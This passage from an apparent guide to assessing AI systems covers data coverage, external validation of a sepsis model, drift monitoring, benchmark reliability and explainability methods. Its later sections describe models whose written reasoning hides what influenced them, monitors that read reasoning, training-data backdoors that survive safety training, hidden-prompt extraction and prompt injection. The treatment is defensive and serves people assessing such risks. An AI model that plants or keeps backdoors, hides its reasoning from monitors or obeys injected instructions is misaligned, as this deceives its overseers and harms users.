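Ten attributes with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. AIST therefore accepts a weaker standard from software testing, pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values has to occur together at least once. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations, and a single image covers 45 of them. Data that meets this standard will include rain at night and a red light in rain, but may not include a red light in rain at night. For the most serious risks, AIST suggests that developers consider covering every combination of three values.

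AIST's requirements for data coverage have three levels, and the strictest apply where failure could harm people. Put as questions, they are roughly these:

- Level 1: Where did the test data come from, and could the way we collected them have favoured some situations? Do we have enough training and test data for each combination on our list?
- Level 2: About how often does each combination occur in real use, and do our data match? Within each combination, is anything else unevenly spread, such as all the night images coming from one city?
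- Level 3: What measure of coverage have we calculated, and how far do the data depart from what we expected?

A team that can't find enough data for some combination may loosen the standard, but it has to record the gap and check that situation when it tests the whole system. This seems more useful than a yes or no, because the people who approve the release can see from the record where there is little evidence.

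The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) adds a check for near-duplicates. Ten thousand measurements from a single machine may contain much less information than a dataset of that size normally would. The guidebook also separates representativeness from balance. A dataset with equal numbers of young and old patients is balanced, but it does not represent a hospital where most patients are old.

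All these questions depend on the list of attributes, and a team can't list what it has not thought of. AIST concedes that a complete analysis is impossible, and adds that a team able to describe every situation in detail could write ordinary software and would gain nothing from machine learning. (AIST published a fourth edition of the guideline in 2024, though it lists English translations only up to the third.)

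### Tests before release

The easiest way to improve on a random test set is to split the data by time and site. A hospital group with records from 2020 to 2025 can train on the years up to 2023 and test on the rest, which imitates use after release. If the group has four hospitals, it can train on three and test on the fourth, repeating this until each has been the test site. Results are usually worse than with a random split, but they are a better estimate of performance on new data. However, a split by time tests the model only on changes that have already happened, and hospitals in one group may share equipment and habits that others lack.

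External validation is stronger evidence, especially when people other than the developer carry it out. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of Epic's models, including the sepsis model, and reports that they performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own figures. Epic released the second version of the sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on their own patients, whereas the first used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

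| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold (score from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits without sepsis that the model cleared | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged visits that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the AUCs were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites of its own. The thresholds did not transfer between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more patients. The table also contains a real example of the share-of-positives effect. The model separated patients with sepsis from those without it better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of its flags was right because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's rate of sepsis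 and everything else had stayed the same, about half of its flags would have been right.

An assessor should check which patients a study excludes and what it counts, because both can change the headline figures. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. The precision of 13% to 26% is for whole hospital visits. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above the threshold.

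External validation alone doesn't remove a weak product from the market. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version and more than 100 organisations still using the old one.

Developers should also report results by subgroup, since a model can perform well on average and still fail for one group. Wong and colleagues compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance was closely linked to how common sepsis was in each group. Small numbers often limit such comparisons. Michigan's data, for example, included only 32 Asian patients with sepsis. If a model catches 60% of 32 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 43% to 77%. A checklist should therefore include the number of cases in each group as well as the percentage, because a comparison based on few cases can miss a real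 difference.

Stress tests check how a model performs in conditions that are rare in the data. Engineers simulate difficulties they anticipate by adding noise to the inputs, dimming images or deleting some fields, and measure how fast performance falls. AIST requires tests with slightly altered inputs from its second level upwards and some formal guarantee of stability at its third, though it acknowledges that methods for providing this guarantee are still under development. The National Academies recommend setting a separate accuracy target for each situation in a catalogue, with the strictest targets where an error would do most harm.

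The last step before release is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. This can reveal that laboratory results arrive an hour later than the stored records show, or that staff leave a certain field empty. Outcomes are also easier to interpret than after release, when doctors respond to the warnings. A patient they treat in time may never develop sepsis, which makes a useful warning look like a false alarm.

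The four health systems used the method in reverse. After switching to the new sepsis model, they kept the old one running without showing staff its output, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The old model's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and it did worse than the new one at every site. A silent trial can't show how staff will react to a system whose warnings are usually wrong. Testing that takes a limited live pilot, like the one Amsterdam ran for a model that screened welfare applications, but the errors in a live pilot affect real people.

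### Watching for drift

AIST lists four things to monitor after release: the model's accuracy, the business results it is supposed to improve, its outputs and its inputs. Accuracy is the most direct measure, but measuring it requires knowing the correct answers. Sometimes these become known in the normal course of business, as when a bank learns a year later who repaid. Sometimes staff have to check a sample by hand. Some answers can never be known. For example, a bank can't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

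If a team doesn't have the correct answers for new data, it can compare the new inputs with old ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, does this for a single quantity, such as applicants' income. For every income level, it calculates the share of old applicants and the share of new applicants who earned less, then reports the largest difference between the two shares. Teams can also watch for changes in the model's confidence. Both methods raise alarms over harmless changes and may miss harmful ones, such as when a recession has made applicants less able to repay but they look the same as before.

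The team should decide before release which results will trigger a new assessment, because people who run a live product are tempted to explain bad numbers away. A hospital might reassess its sepsis model if any of the following happens:

- Fewer than 15% of a month's warnings turn out to be right.
- The share of patients with a warning doubles.
- The hospital changes its laboratory equipment or record software, or starts to treat a new group of patients.
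- The supplier updates the model.

Numerical triggers have to allow for chance. If 20% of warnings are right in the long run and the hospital gets 100 warnings a month, the share that are right will drop below 15% by chance in about one month in twelve. Waiting for two bad months in a row avoids most of these false alarms but delays the response to real drift.

A retrained model can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly, which users find hard to accept. AIST therefore wants developers to set criteria for an acceptable update in advance and to rerun the original tests after each update. For systems that keep learning in use without human checks, it suggests limiting the range of outputs and providing a way to return to an earlier version.

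### Remedies and their limits

A team can fill a gap in the data by collecting what is missing, but this may not be feasible. AIST gives the example of an event that occurs once in a million cases. To get 100 examples in an unbiased sample, a team would need 100 million cases. The team can instead add extra examples of the rare event, but this might lower accuracy on everything else.

Retraining on local data, as with Epic's second model, helps with differences between sites, but it requires enough local records, and someone has to repeat the validation at every site. Retraining on recent data helps with drift, but developers must choose between a small, current dataset and a large, outdated one, and neural networks can lose old abilities when they learn from new examples. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more real cases.

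An organisation can also restrict the system to conditions in which it has tested it. It then needs a way to recognise when those conditions no longer hold, and if it uses another machine learning model for this, that model will make mistakes too. Similarly, the system can pass uncertain cases to a person. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that the model is right 99 times out of 100 when it gives a probability of 99%. Calibration on old data may not hold for new data, and the model can misclassify an unfamiliar case as familiar. Engineers test for this with unusual examples that they have kept out of training, but the National Academies conclude that nobody can check before release whether those examples resemble the unexpected cases the system will encounter.

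### What changes with general-purpose language models

A company that builds a product on someone else's language model rarely knows what the training data contained, so it can't tell which cases the model has already seen. It tends to rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with published scores. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined how far such scores can support real decisions. They reviewed the documentation of 26 benchmarks and compiled BenchRisk, a checklist of 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 countermeasures.

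Each failure in BenchRisk has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and countermeasures reduce one or both. For example, McGregor and colleagues give a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run the benchmark as often as they like. If the benchmark's owners limit how often developers can run it, the likelihood falls to 0.3 and the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, which earns the benchmark 0.56 points. The points add up to scores from 0 to 100 on five dimensions.

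The lowest scores were for longevity, meaning whether results stay meaningful over time. AILuminate, a commercial safety benchmark, scored 75, and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52. The other 24 benchmarks scored 28 or less, and six of them scored zero. The main reason is that academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, and published questions end up in training data. This is leakage on a very large scale, and a company that buys access to a model can't remove it. The company can choose benchmarks with secret questions, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are good.

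Many benchmarks are also unrepresentative. Sixteen of the 26 had no safeguard against defining a task too broadly for the benchmark to cover it reasonably. A high score for "reasoning" or "safety" may therefore be a poor guide to how well a system answers, for instance, tenants' questions about Danish rental law.

BenchRisk relies on expert judgement about severity and likelihood, not on a record of decisions that went wrong. Some of its makers also worked on AILuminate, which got the best overall score. When five of them scored one benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 items (Fleiss' kappa 0.53). This agreement is moderate, about the same as in Lewis and colleagues' card-sorting exercise. The low longevity scores are probably the most dependable finding, because anyone can check that the questions are public.

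Language models are also harder to check because they can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions. The researchers, who work at Google, put each question six times to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. From the results, they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly on four tries each, or sixteen times in a row.

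| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable, since a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each try would get sixteen tries in a row right only 85% of the time. The stricter figure is still more relevant to a product that has to handle the same kind of request all day.

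On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Asking several times and taking the most common answer helps with occasional errors, but not with consistent ones. More reasoning before the answer helps mainly with text. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's result on all sixteen tries from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in tasks that depend on seeing. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

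Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, so these figures do not measure how often the models fail at everyday tasks. They also do not show that people are more reliable, because individual people answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed those that too many people got wrong, and the researchers did not ask them the same question repeatedly.

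Checking that a model gives consistent answers is not enough either, because accuracy can fall without the answers becoming less consistent. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a stress test of 38 language models on problems from a graduate economics exam, adding a piece of irrelevant information lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%. The models' answers were just as stable across five rounds, scoring 0.867 compared with 0.860 before, on a scale where 1 means no changes.

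The best substitute for a benchmark is a private test built from the company's own tasks, with several wordings of each request, some irrelevant details and repeated tries. The size of the test limits how low an error rate it can establish. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent tries, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, which could still mean almost 100 errors a day if the system handles 10,000 requests daily. Repeating one question 300 times would show only how reliably the system answers that question.

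Test results also become outdated when the provider changes the model. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions but could not include it in the final comparison, because by then requests for it were going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company whose product ran on the older model would have had test results for a system it no longer used, so companies should repeat their tests whenever the model version changes.

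## Checking whether the system's decisions can be explained

Performance tests show how often a model is wrong, but not why it flagged a particular firm or refused a particular loan. Many checklists therefore include a question about whether the system is "explainable". The word has several meanings, and a model can be explainable in some senses but not others, so a "yes" is hard to interpret.

### Kinds of explanation and who needs them

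Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three ways in which people can understand a model directly:

- **Simulatability.** A person can take the inputs and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. This is possible with three rules but not with three thousand.
- **Decomposability.** Each input, number and calculation has a meaning that a person can state, such as the points a scoring sheet adds for a missed payment.
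- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the training procedure well enough to predict how it behaves, for instance by proving that it always arrives at a single solution.

When a model has none of these, developers can use a separate method to produce a post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour.

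A team can't show that its system's decisions can be explained just by saying that it uses a decision tree or a linear model. Lipton points out that a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason. The numbers in a simple model can also mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

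In the Danish questionnaire AIRA, Nagbøl and colleagues turn these categories into questions. They ask the data scientist to describe how the algorithm finds its decision rules and how those rules produce a prediction in a specific case. If the model is too opaque for that, the data scientist answers questions about local and global post-hoc explanations instead.

Which kind is needed depends on who will use it:

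| Who | What they need to find out | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model relies on a shortcut or a faulty input | Understandable parts, global explanations, experiments on the model |
| Operator, such as a caseworker | Whether to accept this output | Facts to check it against, and a list of known weaknesses |
| Affected person | Why the decision went this way and what to contest | A correct local explanation in plain words |
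| Regulator or auditor | Whether the system treats all cases properly | Documentation, logs and access for independent tests |

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* requires the team to say whether users need an explanation of a specific output and, if so, what a good one looks like. The team must answer the same questions separately for people affected by the system. The toolkit also suggests showing sample explanations to both groups before launch. The team has less choice where the law gives people a right to an explanation.

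### How a method gives each input a score

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a popular post-hoc method. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes it as showing how much each input contributed to the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose a bank's model predicts default from income and missed payments, and an applicant has a low income and two missed payments. To see what the model predicts without one of these facts, the method replaces it with values from other applicants and averages the model's predictions.

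| Facts taken from this applicant | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Low income only | 16% |
| Two missed payments only | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

If the method adds income first, the risk rises by 6 percentage points. If it adds income after the missed payments, the risk rises by 20. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so income scores (6 + 20) / 2 = 13 points and missed payments score (10 + 24) / 2 = 17. The two scores add up to 30, which is the difference between this applicant's 40% risk and the average of 10%. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them.

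An average income would lower the applicant's predicted risk by 20 points, from 40% to 20%, but the applicant might think the 13 points are the size of that drop.

The scores also depend on the comparison group. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with its wealthier customers, who miss payments about as often as everyone else. The prediction might then be 4% with none of the applicant's facts, 16% with the low income, 12% with the missed payments and 40% with both. Income now scores 20 points and missed payments 16, so the main reason for the refusal has changed even though the model and the applicant are the same.

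### Explanations that disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind feature attribution scores, cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. Researchers measured how similarly the methods ranked the inputs, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median similarity was below 0.5 for methods widely treated as interchangeable.

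Two methods can disagree without either having failed, as with the bank's two explanations, which correctly answer different questions. *GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between methods to how they treat inputs that act together and inputs that are correlated. In the bank's first table, income and missed payments raise the risk by 6 and 10 points separately but by 30 together. SHAP splits the extra 14 points equally between them. Another method, PredDiff, counts all 14 for both inputs, which would give 20 for income and 24 for missed payments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing settings such as the reference group.

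Scores from a single method can also be unstable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined what happens when developers sort a numerical input, such as age, into bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% of cases the SHAP scores changed a lot while the class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, so it is probably safer to tell people which inputs mattered most than to quote exact scores. Rankings are not always stable either. Rerunning LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one case, disturbed the ranking more than the banding did.

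*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied the same explanation method, SHAP, to models that make the same predictions and found that their scores could differ. A bank that replaces its model with an equivalent one might therefore give applicants different reasons for the same decisions.

A team can measure how much its system's explanations vary. It could generate explanations for the same hundred cases several times, repeat this with a second explanation method and with a retrained model, and record how often the top reason changes. If it changes in thirty of the cases, a bank using the system should not state that reason as fact in a letter.

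### Explanations that don't match the model

Explanations can be stable and still be wrong about the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

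An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while using different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model of its scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other facts that correlate with race. Its effects could still be unfair, but somebody trying to correct the model would need to know which inputs it uses.

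For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the output. Rudin shows a picture of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. The maps show which pixels are relevant but not how the model uses them. Reviewers should therefore ask for maps for wrong answers as well as right ones.

Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc methods, acknowledge a study in which such methods produced reassuring explanations for models that nobody had trained. This suggests a cheap check, which is to replace the model's internal numbers with random ones and see whether the explanations change. Two other checks are useful:

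- Change the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and see whether the output changes more than it does after changes to randomly chosen inputs.
- Train a copy of the model on data with a planted shortcut, such as a small mark on every positive image, and see whether the explanation reveals it.

A method that fails these checks is not worth using. One that passes may still miss a shortcut that nobody planted.

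### What explanations do to users' decisions

Even a faithful explanation helps an operator only if it leads to better decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half received written explanations. Independently of this, half saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical details.

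| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate conclusions | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate conclusions | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from about 62% to 65%, because people accepted more advice and most of it was right. The explanations did not help people notice errors, though the slight fall in how often they overruled wrong advice may be due to chance. Participants who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time.

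The separate conclusions made people less likely to overrule wrong advice. This effect appeared when the two conclusions agreed, with the share of wrong advice that people overruled falling from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Both conclusions also came from the same underlying model, which could have made the same mistake twice. If the system had been right less than about 55% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered overall accuracy.

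These participants were not professional car buyers and got no feedback, so specialists might do better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the map, 31% changed for the worse. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. The review also discusses an experiment, not counted among the 51, in which heatmaps did not reduce 92 radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

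Hatherley and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an experiment by Senoner and others, in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had saliency maps than when they had only the AI's output. The maps also made them more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues think that explanations based on similar cases, or on arguments for and against a diagnosis, are more promising because they make clinicians compare alternatives. The two trials that found better diagnoses with such explanations had only 16 and 10 clinicians. Examples also did better in a study with 118 participants, but on measures such as trust and satisfaction, which can be high even when decisions don't improve.

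Asking users whether they found the explanations helpful is therefore a poor test. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists covered by the same review, participants often thought they understood explanations better than they did. A better test is to give staff past cases with known answers, including some the system gets wrong, and show explanations to only half of them. The team should then record separately how often staff accept correct outputs and how often they overrule wrong ones.

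### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write its own explanation, and many models now produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text may not show how the model reached its answer. Lipton warned in 2016 that written explanations trained on human examples could be plausible without being faithful, and later experiments support his warning.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer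 on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is no more reliable than a short one.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked whether one thing was bigger than another, and then asked separately whether the second was bigger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes both times and gave a coherent argument for each answer. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The same Claude model did badly in the experiment with hints, so a good result on one test of faithfulness is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

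Reasoning text is still useful for finding problems. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors detected misbehaviour better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. If the reasoning mentions an applicant's nationality, the team has good grounds to investigate, but nationality may have influenced the answer even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

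All these models are at least a year old, so a team should test the one it plans to use. It could take 200 real cases and add to each an irrelevant detail that might sway the output, such as a colleague's note that the application "looks fine". It can then count how often the output changes and, in those cases, how often the explanation mentions the detail. Some providers supply only a summary of the model's reasoning, which makes omissions harder to interpret.

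Researchers in interpretability try to avoid the problem by studying a model's internal activity directly. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in its *Interpretability team priorities update*, written by Jack Lindsey, that it would concentrate on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Explaining completely how a model works has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company that only buys access to a model usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it should not rely on these methods for a release decision.

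### Whether important decisions require a readable model

Rudin would avoid these problems by using models that people can read. For certain high-stakes decisions, she proposes banning an opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. She also makes a weaker proposal, which would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

Her main example is a machine learning model that uses three rules to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of those facts, almost three quarters of the forms will contain at least one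 error.

Opponents reply that tested performance matters more. *“Just” Accuracy?*, a 2022 article on medical ethics, summarises their argument that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works and rely on evidence that it does. If a readable model misses more tumours than an opaque one, choosing it for its readability harms patients.

Both sides can use an example that Lipton takes from earlier research. A model for pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. Anyone who can read the model can spot the danger of using it to decide who needs care. But a careless reader might conclude that asthma protects people, and a test designed for the actual decision should reveal the problem in an opaque model too.

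Rudin's best reply is that people rarely have to choose between accuracy and readability. When the data consist of meaningful columns such as age and income, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions considerably. COMPAS is a weaker example than it looks because experts designed it without machine learning, though Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted rearrest no better than readable ones. Her argument is convincing for loans and grants. It is more limited for images, where she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, and for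 language models, which no short list of rules can replace.

*“Just” Accuracy?* raises a different objection, that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. On this view, a patient who is refused treatment is owed reasons even if the model is accurate. Hatherley and colleagues note that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and that people rely on them anyway. That is a fair point about double standards, but it is also a reason to be more careful with human explanations. Lipton, for example, mentions admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" disguised discrimination.

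Rudin's weaker proposal would suit most checklists because it replaces a general argument with a measurement. The team builds the best readable model it can and tests it and the opaque model on the same new data. Suppose a readable version of the grant model catches 75% of the frauds instead of 80% and wrongly flags no more honest firms. With 200 frauds, it misses ten more, which costs the agency another 50,000 euros. Managers can then decide whether rules that caseworkers and applicants can understand are worth that much. Amsterdam, for example, chose an explainable model to screen welfare applications.

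### Reducing the risk when a model stays opaque

Nagbøl and colleagues recommend envelopment, which limits the harm an AI system's unexplained errors can do but does not explain its decisions. The idea comes from robotics, where factories cage industrial robots so that the robots can work without injuring anyone. An organisation can similarly restrict an AI system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. For the grant model, the software could enforce the conditions of use that the agency wrote down beforehand and allow only two outputs, "check" and "no flag", so that the model cannot reject an application.

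Outputs that a person can verify also reduce the need for explanations. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations failed to expose errors because they described how the system reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. A caseworker can't check a fraud score of 0.83. If the system instead reports that the company on the form was dissolved in March and links to the entry in the business register, the caseworker can confirm or reject this in a minute without knowing how the model produced it. This works when checking is much quicker than doing the whole task by hand, which is often not true of predictions about the future.

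So that staff can investigate when something goes wrong, the organisation should log each decision's inputs, the model version, the output, any explanation the system showed and what the caseworker did next. Staff can then rerun a disputed case, change one input at a time and look for similar cases. They may also find that caseworkers accept every output within seconds, which means no one is really checking the decisions.

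Access is hardest to obtain for a model that somebody else owns, and an organisation has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS indicates that people could understand the model if its owner published it, so it is opaque because it is secret rather than because it is complex. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* asks how the team will make sure that third-party components allow the type of explanation required. Useful contract terms include:

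- a list of the inputs the model uses and a description of its training data
- permission to run enough test queries to repeat the checks on explanations
- notice before the supplier changes the model, and access to the old version for disputed cases
- the right to let an independent auditor inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement

If the supplier refuses all of these, the organisation can still test the product's outputs on its own cases, but it should not promise anyone an explanation of those outputs.

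## Checking for security weaknesses

The tests described so far assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. If a model that screens grant applications gets 1% of cases wrong, those cases normally turn up at random, but a fraudster will look for them and exploit them repeatedly. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to security, and assessors have to start by considering who might attack the system.

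### Who can reach what

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. In an AI system, attackers might reach the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, sort attackers by position. One kind can tamper with components before they arrive, another can only send requests to the finished system, and a third is an insider with authorised access to data. Listing positions is a practical way to begin answering the question "Who are the new threat actors?" in the UK government's toolkit, because a team can do it without guessing at anyone's identity.

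The threat model should also cover what attackers know. NIST calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, and "black-box" if the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the results. Testers should try white-box attacks to find the worst case, even though few outsiders have that much knowledge. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because attacks developed on a freely downloadable model can work on closed models too.

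For a system that acts through tools, the team also has to list the files, accounts and functions it can reach and the addresses it can write to. An attacker who controls a chatbot that only knows a shop's opening hours can embarrass the shop. If the chatbot can also search the customer database, the attacker may be able to do so too.

### The main weaknesses

**Poisoned training data.** Attackers who tamper with training data may plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor because the test data don't contain the trigger. NIST warns that a fairly small share of poisoned data can be enough, and that attackers may be able to buy web domains from which developers download training data. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* asks whether data come from a current list of trusted sources,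 with management approval for exceptions. It also asks whether the team verifies datasets with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one its publisher released, but that release may already contain poisoned examples.

After a model is released, attackers can also alter its inputs so that it misreads them, often in ways people don't notice. NIST mentions stop signs that image-recognition software took for speed limit signs. Stress tests with random noise are a weak check because an attacker picks the most harmful change available. The toolkit's question is whether developers trained the model under conditions that mimic an attack. Such training helps, but it can lower accuracy on normal inputs. NIST also cites a proof that detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Where an error could injure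 someone, a second source of information, such as a map of known stop signs, is a useful safeguard.

By sending many queries, attackers may be able to copy parts of a model, work out whether a certain person's record was in the training data, or recover some of that data. Language models can also reveal the developer's hidden instructions. For certain combinations of model and dataset, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of these hidden prompts. The assessor should ask what an outsider could learn from the outputs over many queries, and whether the system needs all the private data it holds. The most dependable defence is to leave secrets out of the training data and the prompt. Developers can also limit the number of queries and return less detail, for example a decision without its exact probability. Returning less detail conflicts with the advice to give auditors and affected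 people more information, so it may be best to give detailed outputs only to people the organisation has identified.

**Compromised third-party components.** A team that downloads a model, dataset or plug-in also takes on its supplier's security problems. Researchers have found that backdoors in a model can survive further training by its new owner, even training meant to make the model safer. One question in the toolkit is how the team ensures that third-party data, software and hardware are secure in the setting where it will use them. A good answer includes a list of components with exact versions, checks that each file is the original, and scans for known vulnerabilities. Scanners look for software faults and usually miss bad behaviour that a model has learned. NIST therefore advises designers to treat the model as an untrusted part of the system.

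Language models are vulnerable to **prompt injection** because they receive their developer's instructions and outside material, such as web pages and emails, as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides them in something the model will read later, and the user is often the victim. A checklist should ask which text written by outsiders reaches the model and what the model can do after reading it. Developers can train models to give some sources more authority than others, mark outside text as untrusted, and filter suspicious passages. According to NIST, none of these measures offers full protection.

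**Excessive permissions.** According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, divides this weakness into functions the system doesn't need, more access than its task requires, and too much freedom to act without approval. An assessor can ask what the worst outcome would be if a stranger chose all the system's actions for a day. The defence is to remove tools and limit what the rest can do and access. This also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes, much as envelopment does for opaque models.

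### How the security lists are organised

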